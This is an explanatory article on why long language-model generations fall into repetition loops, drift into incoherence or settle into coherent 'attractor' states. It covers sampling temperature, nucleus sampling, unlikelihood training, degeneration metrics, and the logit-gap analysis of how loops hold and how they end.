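# Attractor states and degenerate text in long language-model generations

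## How a model continues its own text, and the ways that can go wrong

A large language model generates text one piece at a time. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The same procedure produces a chatbot's reply, a chapter of a novel and the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In long generations, the text often stops developing. It may repeat a sentence until it reaches the length limit, keep returning to one subject, or turn into nonsense. Many researchers describe these outcomes with terms from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes when the same rule is applied to it repeatedly.

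### From text to a chosen token

The pieces are tokens, which are whole words or fragments such as "ing". GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is still used in many experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A good model gives "get" a far higher probability than "gets" after the words "Alice was beginning to", an example from *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2026) by Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima.

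The network itself produces no probabilities. Its output is one raw score per token, the logit, and a formula, the softmax, converts the scores. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can choose. The name comes from physics. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that the softmax has exactly the form of the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the chance of finding a system at a certain temperature in a state of a certain energy; minus the logit stands in for the energy.

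Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities, rounded to two places, would be:

| Temperature | Token with logit 3 | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but not their ranking. At a given temperature, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. That difference is 1 for the first and second tokens, so the first is exp(1/T) times as likely as the second, which is about 7.4 times at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. If the same choice came up a thousand times in a long text, the least likely token would appear about twice at T = 0.5, 35 times at T = 1 and 122 times at T = 2.

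As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. It removes chance, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same text.

High temperatures cause trouble because a model's vocabulary has a very long tail of unlikely tokens. Imagine one sensible token with a logit of 15 and 49,999 senseless ones with a logit of 0. At T = 1, the sensible token has a probability of 98.5 percent. At T = 2, it has 3.5 percent. None of the senseless tokens is likely on its own, but there are so many that sampling nearly always picks one of them. Many systems therefore cut off the tail before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a report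 on faults in the servers behind the company's Claude models, describes the cut as a way to avoid nonsensical output and gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values of p.

### The output becomes the input

After the software picks a token, it adds that token to the context, which is the model's only input and consists of the prompt and all the text so far. In Farid's notation, the context sₙ and the new token yₙ₊₁ form the next context, sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁). The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during generation, so only the text differs from one step to the next. After a prompt of 20 tokens and a reply of 1,000, about 98 percent of the context is the model's own output. This dependence of new output on earlier output is usually called self-conditioning. An ordinary model cannot remove a token it has already generated, so a reasoning model that has made a mistake can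 only add text that corrects it.

During training, the model predicts each next token from real text, never from its own samples. This mismatch with how the model is later used is called exposure bias. A mistake during generation leaves the model with a context slightly unlike anything in its training data, which can make another mistake more likely. But the same feedback also keeps a text coherent. For example, a character keeps her name from page to page because the name is in the context. Mistakes also do not always compound. Anthropic said its tests had missed several weeks of faulty output partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

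### Attractors, basins and limit cycles

An attractor is a state or pattern of behaviour that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The pendulum of a wound-up grandfather clock has two attractors, hanging still and swinging steadily. After a very light push, the swing dies away until the pendulum hangs still. After a harder push, the clockwork keeps the pendulum moving, and it ends up with the same swing and beat whatever the exact strength of the push. The starting points that lead to an attractor are called its basin, so the light pushes make up the basin of the motionless state and the harder pushes make up the basin of the steady swing. The steady swing is also a limit cycle, an attractor that repeats with a fixed period.

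In text generation, an attractor is a pattern of output that a model tends to enter from many starting points and then stays in or returns to. Its basin is the set of starting points, in practice mostly prompts, that lead to it. A paragraph that repeats endlessly behaves like a limit cycle. So do two texts that alternate, which can happen when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own paraphrases.

A screenshot of a chatbot repeating itself is not enough to meet these definitions. It shows what the model did from one starting point, but not what it would have done after a small change to the text. Farid grades each borrowed concept by the evidence for it. For generated text, he lists repetition loops, described as limit cycles, among the things researchers have measured in real models. He lists basins, which would divide prompts into those that fall into loops and those that do not, as conjecture.

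The analogy also has a firm limit, which Farid himself states. The clock returns to the same state every couple of seconds, but a text never returns to an earlier state, because the context only grows. A context with fifty copies of a sentence differs from one with fifty-one, and the model may well assign different logits in the two cases. Any claim that a text has reached an attractor therefore describes only the most recent stretch of tokens. Text generation can also differ from the clock by being random. Under plain sampling at any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, so the text can leave the loop at any step, however rarely that happens.

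Nakaishi and colleagues also have a reservation about the term "limit cycle". A single looping text has a fixed period, but when they analysed many low-temperature texts from a small open model, the number of distinct periods kept growing with the length of the texts. A limit cycle, such as a clock's, repeats a single orbit. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses the language of attractors with similar care, as a way to interpret older findings on "text degeneration", the field's established name for repetitive and bland output, and not to replace them.

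### Four kinds of output, all called glitches

In a verbatim loop, the model repeats the same string of words. Nakaishi and colleagues give an example typical of low temperatures, in which the line "The number of schools in the United States" recurs. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8 percent of all generations, often with long repeated phrases that averaged 186 characters. The rate was 1.9 percent for the DeepSeek models and 10.3 percent for the Qwen models. The paper concludes that the repetition is systematic model behaviour rather than the result of random decoding errors. The length of the phrases supports this better than the rates do, since a chance error would be very unlikely to reproduce 186 characters. We can probably infer little about chatbots from these rates, because earlier work had already found degenerate text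 to be common when models run without the usual chat format.

A coherent attractor is harder to spot because every sentence in it is readable. The best-known case comes from conversations between two copies of one Claude model, where each copy's output is the other's input. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish of Anthropic discuss how these conversations drift into something like Eastern mysticism. The interviewer opens by reading an example aloud, "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". A transcript in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post on possible explanations, gradually shrinks to stage directions such as "Perfect stillness". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety and behaviour, devotes a section to the pattern. In a passage that Nautilus quotes, the card describes it as a "remarkably strong and unexpected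 attractor state" that arose without intentional training for such behaviour.

A model can also get stuck while appearing to reason carefully. Farid gave school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, and found that below its recommended temperature of 0.6 it rethought the same step until it ran out of tokens. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) explains that standard filters look for repeated strings of words, so they miss reasoning that keeps returning to the same idea in slightly different words. These loops are not sharply separate from verbatim ones, since a model may begin by rewording a step and end by copying it. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping had become milder as models grew and their instruction data improved, but severe cases came back with reasoning models.

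Incoherent text consists of words that do not form meaningful sentences. The simplest way to produce it is to sample at high temperature, which makes the many unlikely tokens in the vocabulary's long tail more probable. Nakaishi and colleagues print a sample that begins "detached speeches tailor hello cellular networks". The model still computes its logits as usual, and the sampler applies the temperature correctly. It takes measurements over many texts to determine whether the change from repetition at low temperature to incoherence at high temperature is a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

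Faults in the serving software can also garble text. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began sending users nonsense that resembled high-temperature output. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reproduced one example, which included the phrase "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". OpenAI traced the problem to the step that chooses the numbers standing for tokens. On certain configurations of graphics processors, the low-level code returned incorrect results, so the system picked slightly wrong numbers. In August 2025, a different fault at Anthropic occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who had asked a question in English might find the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer.

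In both cases the model's weights were undamaged. The evidence is clearer for Anthropic's incident, because the fault was in the company's own servers and did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Self-conditioning still plays a part in such incidents, because a wrong token joins the context like any other and the model then continues from text that contains the error.

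One generation can pass through more than one of these conditions. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a model that wrote eighteen coherent chapters. In chapters 19 and 20 the grammar broke down into loosely related words, and in chapter 21 the output settled into a fixed sequence of phrases such as "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered". The paper attributes this to an "attention collapse", in which the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier text no longer focuses on anything. That explanation is based on one failed run, and other causes could produce the same pattern, but the run still shows that incoherent text can later turn into a loop. The first eighteen chapters may be an example of what Farid's list of concepts calls a metastable state, which holds a system for a very long time without being an attractor. He conjectures that long coherent stretches before drift are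 of this kind.

People call all of these failures "glitches", whatever the cause. The AI Incident Database lists the 2024 ChatGPT episode, a serving fault with a known origin, as a "ChatGPT Glitch" (*Incident 642*). When users of xAI's chatbot Grok complained of "pure word salad" in August 2026, Gizmodo reported that the official Grok account called it a "rare temporary generation glitch", a description that fits a serving fault and a badly chosen temperature equally well. The wording of a bad output seldom shows which of the two caused it. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the sampling settings and, ideally, the same prompt run on other hardware with the same weights.

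## How machine text departs from human text

The oldest evidence about long generations comes from giving a model the opening of a real document and comparing its continuation with what the human author wrote next. Most of the well-known results date from 2019 and 2020 and concern GPT-2 or models of its generation, so their percentages are not failure rates for current systems. But they revealed two opposite ways generated text can go wrong, and researchers still use the same measures.

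### The most probable text is not typical text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large. The prompts were the openings of web documents that the model had not seen in training. The weights stayed the same throughout, and only the decoding method, the rule for choosing tokens, varied. Their main yardstick was perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text:

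PPL = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
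|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A passage counted as a loop if it ended with at least three repeats of the same phrase. Beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and finally returns the most probable one, looks better than greedy decoding on this measure, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams also produce shorter texts, which have less room to loop.

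The model gave the human text a much lower probability per token than the beam-search loops, so the loops can't be explained by beam search failing to find the good continuations. Nearly every token in a loop had a high probability, while human text alternated between predictable stretches and unlikely words that carried the information.

The most probable text can be unlike a typical one, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence almost never occurs, and a typical run contains about 40 tails. Similarly, a text in which every word is the most likely choice is not a typical text.

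The most probable text is repetitive and not just bland, partly because of self-reinforcement, in which a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues observed this even for phrases made of random tokens. They also conjectured that text in which every word is as predictable as possible breaks a rule of ordinary communication, since speakers avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued. If that is right, larger models trained in the same way would not solve the problem.

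Passages from plain sampling almost never looped, but their perplexity was nearly twice that of human text, and many made no sense. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the long tail of unlikely tokens and proposed nucleus sampling, the top-p cut, which rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps so that they add up to one. The number of tokens it keeps depends on the context. After "The capital of France is", one token may hold nearly all the probability, and always keeping the top 40 would admit 39 poor candidates. After "She opened the door and saw a", hundreds of words are plausible, and the same cutoff would exclude most of them.

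With p = 0.95, nucleus sampling came close to human text on both measures in the table. It also had the best score, 0.97, on a test that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling with k = 640 was close behind at 0.94, and it looped exactly as often as the human authors did. Cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens seems to have mattered more than the exact rule for where to cut. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave the practice a theoretical basis in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), by proving that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token left has a nonzero probability in real language.

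### Is decoding or training to blame?

Holtzman and colleagues attributed the loops to searching for the most probable text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective instead. Standard training maximises likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the real next token. They argued that this leaves too much probability on repeats and common words, and that changing the decoding method only hides the error.

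In greedy continuations from a model trained on Wikipedia articles, 44 percent of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. The model also repeated words too often when it predicted a single word after human text, where its own output could play no part. Its top choice had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the real next word.

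The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because a language model's top choices could be less varied than human text even if its probabilities were exactly right. For example, a forecaster who knew the biased coin's exact probabilities would name heads as the most likely result of every toss, although some tosses would land tails.

Their experiment with a new objective is better evidence. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for probability placed on a set C of unwanted tokens:

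loss = −log p(real next token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over the tokens c in C

The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. With natural logarithms and α = 1, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. In the first version, C contains the tokens already in the context, except the correct next token. In the second, the model writes a continuation during training, and the penalty applies to tokens in that continuation's repeated sequences.

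Together, the two versions cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 0.442 to 0.058 under greedy decoding, and from 0.523 to 0.013 under beam search. Perplexity on human text rose only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Two models can therefore predict human text almost equally well and still repeat themselves at very different rates.

Crowdworkers also preferred the new model's text to the standard model's in 82 percent of comparisons when both models used beam search. When the standard model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the new model's text in 59 percent of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers, though, preferred it in 83 percent.

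I think the evidence supports both the view that decoding causes loops and the view that training does. Changing the decoding method while keeping the weights fixed can make loops common or rare, and so can changing the training while keeping the decoding method fixed. But unlikelihood training penalizes repetition directly, so its success shows that training can remove loops. It doesn't show that the standard objective alone caused them.

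In *DharmaOCR*, a paper on document transcription, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) also attribute degeneration to several interacting causes, including the training objective and the decoding strategy. They trained small models on pairs of outputs in which the worse example was often a loop, and the rate of degeneration fell by up to 87.6 percent compared with the same models before this training.

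### Drift towards noise

Loops appear when decoding favours the most probable tokens, but under plain sampling the same kind of model drifts towards less predictable text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, tracked the entropy of each new word, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. The exponential of entropy gives an effective number of plausible choices, on the same scale as perplexity. If a model wrote as people do, this number would stay level as the text grew longer.

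GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, and the equivalent figure for its own long generations was 61.2. All four models tested had a higher figure for generated text than for human text. For an older type of network trained on news text, the figures were 49.4 and 29.8, respectively.

Their mathematics explains how an accurate model can drift this far. A model could write texts of T words and match human language perfectly, except that at each word it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. The flaw would hardly show in a test on human text, because 1/T is tiny. Yet about 63 percent of the model's own texts would switch to random words before the end. Standard training does little to correct such errors because of exposure bias.

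Braverman and colleagues also proposed a correction that adjusts each candidate word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. In one older network, this lowered the perplexity of long generations by almost 20 points.

*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) placed both failures on one scale, the surprise of each token, measured in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the token's probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 has a surprise of 5 bits. The average surprise over a text is the H in the formula for perplexity.

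In 900-token texts generated with the smallest GPT-2, average surprise fell and repetition increased as the text grew when top-k or nucleus sampling kept very few tokens. This is called the boredom trap. When sampling kept nearly all tokens, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which is called the confusion trap. Moderate settings avoided both. For a given model, the amount of repetition depended almost entirely on average surprise, whichever sampling method was used.

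The Mirostat algorithm adjusts sampling to keep the text's surprise near a target set by the user. After each token, it compares the token's surprise with the target and changes how many candidates it allows at the next step. If the text starts to loop, surprise drops and the algorithm allows less likely tokens.

Forty-three people rated texts with an average surprise of 2.5, 3, 4 or 5 bits, and they liked the 3-bit texts best. Basu and colleagues' example human passage measured about 5.3 bits. The ratings suggest that the best target for a small model may be lower than the perplexity of human text, which Holtzman and colleagues had argued generated text should match. A weak model often can't continue sensibly after sampling an unlikely word, whereas a person can choose such a word for a good reason. Measured surprise also depends on the scoring model. Human text averaged only 3.6 bits under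 GPT-2 Large in Holtzman and colleagues' study, so no fixed range of bits identifies coherent text.

### What the measures catch and miss

Perplexity needs a model to do the scoring, but several other measures need only the text. Most of them count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens:

- Repeated n-grams: rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)
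- Distinct n-grams: distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)
- Compression ratio: original size / compressed size
- Entropy per token: −Σ f(w) log₂ f(w), where f(w) is the share of the text made up by the word w

The last of these depends only on word frequencies in the finished text. It differs from the entropy that Braverman and colleagues tracked, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word.

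Consider three passages of 16 words each, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

- Loop: "The bus was late the bus was late the bus was late the bus was late."
- Ordinary: "The bus was late so we walked to the station and missed the last train home."
- Paraphrased loop: "The bus was late our coach ran behind that service came overdue its arrival was delayed."

For compression, assume a simple program that replaces each repeat of an earlier string with a copying instruction three characters long. For perplexity, assume a model that gives each word a probability of 0.9 if it continues an exact repetition of the whole phrase and 1/32 otherwise.

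| Measure | Loop | Ordinary | Paraphrased loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated four-grams | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct single words | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Compression ratio | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy per token (bits) | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Perplexity | 2.6 | 32 | 32 |

Every measure separates the first passage from the second. None detects that the third says the same thing four times, and two score it as more varied than the ordinary passage, because ordinary English reuses words such as "the". The third passage would probably be somewhat more predictable to a real model than to the one assumed here, but perplexity would still not show why.

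Partial loops cause a milder version of the same problem. Welleck and colleagues show a continuation in which a basketball player is named to one team after another on a series of dates. The sentence frame repeats, but the changing dates create new four-grams, so the passage scores 0.277, compared with 0.787 for a passage that repeats "We're going to crash". Detecting a loop of ideas requires comparing meanings, for example with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

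The counts also cannot detect nonsense. Shuffling the ordinary passage would leave its word entropy unchanged and create no repeated four-grams. Its perplexity would rise, but perplexity would also be higher for an unusual but sensible text. Text length also limits word entropy, which cannot exceed 4 bits for 16 words, so only texts of similar length are comparable. Measures of how words correlate over long distances capture some of the structure that these counts miss.

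### When repetition improves the score

Low perplexity can mean that a text is fluent or that it is stuck in repetition. This ambiguity has become a practical problem for diffusion language models, which start with random noise for a whole passage and refine it over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *ELF* (2026) introduced a family of such models that work with token embeddings and convert them into tokens only at the last step. It reported lower generative perplexity than leading rivals, meaning that the generated text was more predictable to a separate model.

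ELF's samples are also more repetitive than human text, and repetition lowers generative perplexity, so ranking models by perplexity alone can favor a model that repeats itself. To guard against this, *RangeSWA* (2026), which extends ELF to longer texts, reports word entropy and repeated four-grams alongside perplexity and flags any ELF setting whose average entropy falls below a set threshold.

The repetition seems to come from a feedback loop inside the refinement process. At each step, the model makes a guess at the finished passage, and the next step receives that guess as an extra input. Diffusion researchers call this self-conditioning, a narrower sense of the word than the general dependence of new text on old. If uₖ is the average of the guess over all positions in the passage, and u* is a point that the feedback leaves unchanged, then near that point

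uₖ₊₁ − u* ≈ J(uₖ − u*) + fₖ

The matrix J describes how strongly the model responds to its previous guess, and fₖ is the effect of the rest of the refinement process. If J shrinks every deviation, the guesses move towards a stable point close to u*. If it shrinks deviations more slowly in one direction than in all the others, the remaining deviation soon lies almost entirely in that direction. For example, if one deviation keeps 90 percent of its size at each step and another keeps 30 percent, then after ten steps about 35 percent of the first remains and almost none of the second.

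Measurements on ELF fit this picture. Early in the process, the two slowest-shrinking directions shrank at about the same rate, but four fifths of the way through, the slowest kept about three times as much of its size per step as the next. When researchers froze the rest of the process and ran only the feedback, the guesses converged to a fixed point. This is a more literal attractor than a loop in ordinary generation, because the guess stays the same size while an ordinary model's context keeps growing. But the analysis holds only near the fixed point, and in the real process the rest of the passage keeps changing.

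Interventions give the strongest evidence that the feedback matters. Turning the feedback off cut the average share of repeated four-grams from about 7 percent to 0.1 percent, but an automatic grammar score fell from 80 to 52 out of 100. A gentler method estimated the direction in which repetitive samples differ from the others and subtracted a little of it from each guess. This lowered repetition from 7.28 to 4.48 percent with little loss of quality on most other measures. The estimated direction only partly matched the slowest direction of the feedback, so the one-dimensional account is probably a simplification.

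## Why a repetition loop holds, and what it takes to leave one

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the self-reinforcement that Holtzman and colleagues had noticed in repeated phrases. They repeated a sentence in the context and recorded the probability the model gave each token of the next copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used a 750-million-parameter model, about the size of GPT-2 Large, trained only on Wikipedia articles. They repeated each sentence 100 times and averaged the results over 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

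In all three sets, over 90 percent of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability then rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding produces. The first copy had no text before it, so some of the initial jump may come from having any context at all. But that can't explain the jump for random strings, because a phrase like "backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine" is likely only if it has already appeared in the context.

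Newer models show the same effect. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) pasted up to 200 copies of a loop into the contexts of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They tracked the log-odds of the next loop token, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is its probability. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies, then kept rising slowly in most models. After 200 copies, the median ranged from 6 (odds of about 400 to 1) to 18 (about 66 million to 1). Researchers usually attribute the rise to circuits in the network that copy earlier text.

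Language models learn to repeat text even though people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Names and set phrases recur all the time, so copying whatever followed a word last time is often a good guess. To test how much the training text matters, Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on three sets of Wikipedia sentences and counted the greedy continuations that fell into loops. The share was 60 percent after training on ordinary passages, 96 percent with passages of unrelated sentences that still shared many common words, and 1.7 percent when any five neighbouring sentences had almost no words in common. Nobody could train a useful model on such unnatural text, but the result shows that feeding output back as input causes loops only if the model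 has also learned to copy.

### What a finite number of states guarantees

A simple counting argument seems to show that greedy decoding must eventually loop. Suppose a model sees only the last K tokens and has a vocabulary of V tokens. There are V^K possible windows of text, so at least one must occur twice in the first V^K + 1 windows. Greedy decoding always continues a given window the same way, so from then on the text repeats exactly.

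The argument is sound, but it explains very little about real loops. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, it guarantees a repeat only within about 10^4,699 tokens. Even if the next token followed a fixed rule with no pattern, the text would typically run for about the square root of that number before repeating. In Farid's experiments, GPT-2 settled into loops within 320 tokens, and the median loop was 23 tokens long. The model had gone through almost none of the possible windows by then, so short loops must come from what it has learned.

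Plain sampling at a temperature above zero eventually leaves any loop, with probability 1. The windows form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Every next token has a probability above zero and there are finitely many windows, so there is a smallest next-token probability, ε > 0. At every step the text leaves the loop with probability at least ε, so the chance that it stays for N steps is at most (1 − ε)^N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Any window can also follow any other within K steps, so the chain can't stay forever in only some of the windows, and the long-run share of time it spends in each one doesn't depend on the prompt. Loops can still last a long time. If each token continues the loop with probability 0.9999, leaving takes 10,000 tokens on average.

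Both guarantees fail when the context keeps growing. No context ever recurs, so greedy decoding need not enter a cycle, and the result about long-run shares no longer applies. With sampling, the text can still leave the loop from every context, but because there are infinitely many contexts, the chance of leaving may have no lower bound above zero. If that chance shrinks fast enough from one copy to the next, the text may never leave.

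According to Guan and Huang, Fu and colleagues derived bounds in 2021 on the probability of repetition in first-order Markov models, where the next token depends only on the one before. Guan and Huang say these bounds are hard to extend to language models in general. Xu and colleagues object that self-reinforcement depends on text much further back. In a first-order model, the fiftieth repetition of a loop is exactly as likely as the first. Under greedy decoding, such a model also could not produce the loop Xu and colleagues give as an example, because every word would always have the same successor. Their loop repeats the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", in which "the" is followed once by "southern" and once by "northern".

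### The logit gap as a barrier

As long as the text stays in a loop, chance plays no part in what the context contains. The logits at each step are therefore fixed numbers, and Farid uses them to calculate the exact probability of leaving at any temperature. The important quantity is the logit gap Δ, the difference between the logit of the token that continues the loop and that of its best competitor. If there were only one competitor, the softmax would give

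probability of leaving at this step = e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)) ≈ e^(−Δ/T)

The approximation holds when the gap is several times larger than the temperature. Each additional competitor adds a term of the same form. At low temperatures, the smallest gap in the loop matters most.

This is the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends on e^(−barrier/temperature). The same factor applies to a particle escaping from a hollow under random kicks, where the escape time grows exponentially with the hollow's depth. In a repetition loop, the logit gap corresponds to that depth. Unlike the particle, which has to climb the side of the hollow, the sampler can leave in a single draw.

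The formula gives a rough rule for how hot the sampling must be. Suppose that each step offers one way out, with gap Δ. Over N steps, the expected number of exits is about N e^(−Δ/T). Setting this to one and solving for T gives

T ≈ Δ / ln N

At this temperature, the text has left the loop within N steps with a probability of about 63 percent. For a gap of 8, the rule gives:

| Steps available | Temperature needed |
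|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 0.69 |

A loop that looks permanent in a short reply may end in a longer one generated at the same temperature. But length has only a weak effect, since a hundred times as many steps lowers the temperature needed to leave the loop by only 40 percent.

N in this rule counts chances to leave the loop, not necessarily tokens. If the model can leave a 20-token loop at only one step per cycle, 1,000 tokens give it 50 chances, and the required temperature rises to about 2.0. If every step has 100 competing tokens with the same gap, 1,000 tokens give it 100,000 chances, and the required temperature falls to 0.69. Real loops have many competitors. In Farid's measurements, a formula that assumed one competitor per cycle overestimated the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving by a median of 37 percent for GPT-2 and 39 percent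 for Pythia-160M, a similarly small open model.

### Can a loop hold forever?

Self-reinforcement changes the gap from one copy to the next. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the probabilities of leaving during each successive copy. The chance of never leaving is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, which is greater than zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

If a loop has one competitor per copy at T = 1, and the gap starts at 2 and grows by one with each copy, the probabilities of leaving are at most 0.135, 0.050, 0.018 and so on. Over infinitely many copies, these bounds add up to 0.214, so the text has at least a 79 percent chance of staying in the loop forever, although it could leave during any copy.

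If the gap levels off at 5, the chance of leaving never falls below about 0.7 percent per copy, and the chance of still being in the loop after 1,000 copies is 0.1 percent. At T = 0.5, the same loop lasts about 22,000 copies on average, so a normal reply would end before the loop did. A gap that grows with the logarithm of the copy number c, Δ_c = Δ₁ + γ ln c, lies between these cases. Farid proves that such a loop can hold forever at temperatures below γ and must eventually end at γ or above.

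To find out which case is real, Farid gave 40 short prompts to the smallest GPT-2 and to Pythia-160M and decoded 320 tokens greedily. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop. GPT-2's median gap rose from 0.36 in the second copy to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Pythia's rose from 0.47 in the second copy to 1.83 in the sixth and 2.77 in the tenth. A curve that levels off fitted the gaps best in 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with median ceilings of 4.2 and 3.6. The network's internal state also came closer to an exact repeat with each copy, which would explain why the logits stopped changing.

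The escape probabilities followed the Arrhenius law closely, but this is weak support for the theory, because the law follows almost directly from the softmax formula. The real findings are the sizes of the gaps and the way they grow, and these come from a single-author preprint on small models, with at most one billion parameters. A 320-token text also has room for only about 14 copies of a typical loop, so slow growth could easily look like levelling off. Chen and Wang's curves mostly kept rising over 200 copies, which is a reason for some caution about the apparent levelling off. However, those curves tracked the median token, and a text usually escapes at the loop's weakest point. The gap can't grow without limit, because a network with fixed weights produces bounded logits.

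For GPT-2, the median temperature at which a loop had a 50% chance of surviving fell from 0.67 over one copy to 0.40 over 1,024 copies, as a logarithmic rule predicts. The figures for long texts are extrapolated by assuming that the last measured copy repeats unchanged. Loops were also harder to leave in larger models. Among Pythia models trained on the same data, the median ceiling of the gap rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion.

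### When the sampler removes the way out

Top-p sampling can rule out every token except the one that continues the loop. With p = 0.9, this happens once the loop token has a probability of at least 0.9. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position in a loop locks and stays locked, the text can never leave the loop.

They tested this on 150 sentences and snippets per model, including list items and lines of code. Under top-p 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent were locked throughout the last ten copies measured, while plain sampling locked none. Lower temperatures make locking easier if the software applies the temperature before the top-p cut. At T = 0.7, for instance, a loop token locks once its original probability reaches 0.823.

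A very small chance of escaping a loop can be almost as bad as none. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output, such as tables and JSON, 360 times with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 texts looped until the limit. With plain sampling at the same temperature of 0.6, which always leaves some chance of escape, 53 still did. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number of looping texts to 24. Llama-3.1-8B looped until the limit 54, 40 and 0 times under the same three settings.

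### Penalties that grow and penalties that don't

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. This narrows the gap between the loop token and any competitor that is new to the text. But self-reinforcement widens the gap again with every copy, so a fixed penalty may soon be too small. Under top-p 0.9, a token is certain to be chosen once its probability reaches 0.9. A fixed penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 0.9945, but after 200 copies the median loop token was above it in all eleven of Chen and Wang's models.

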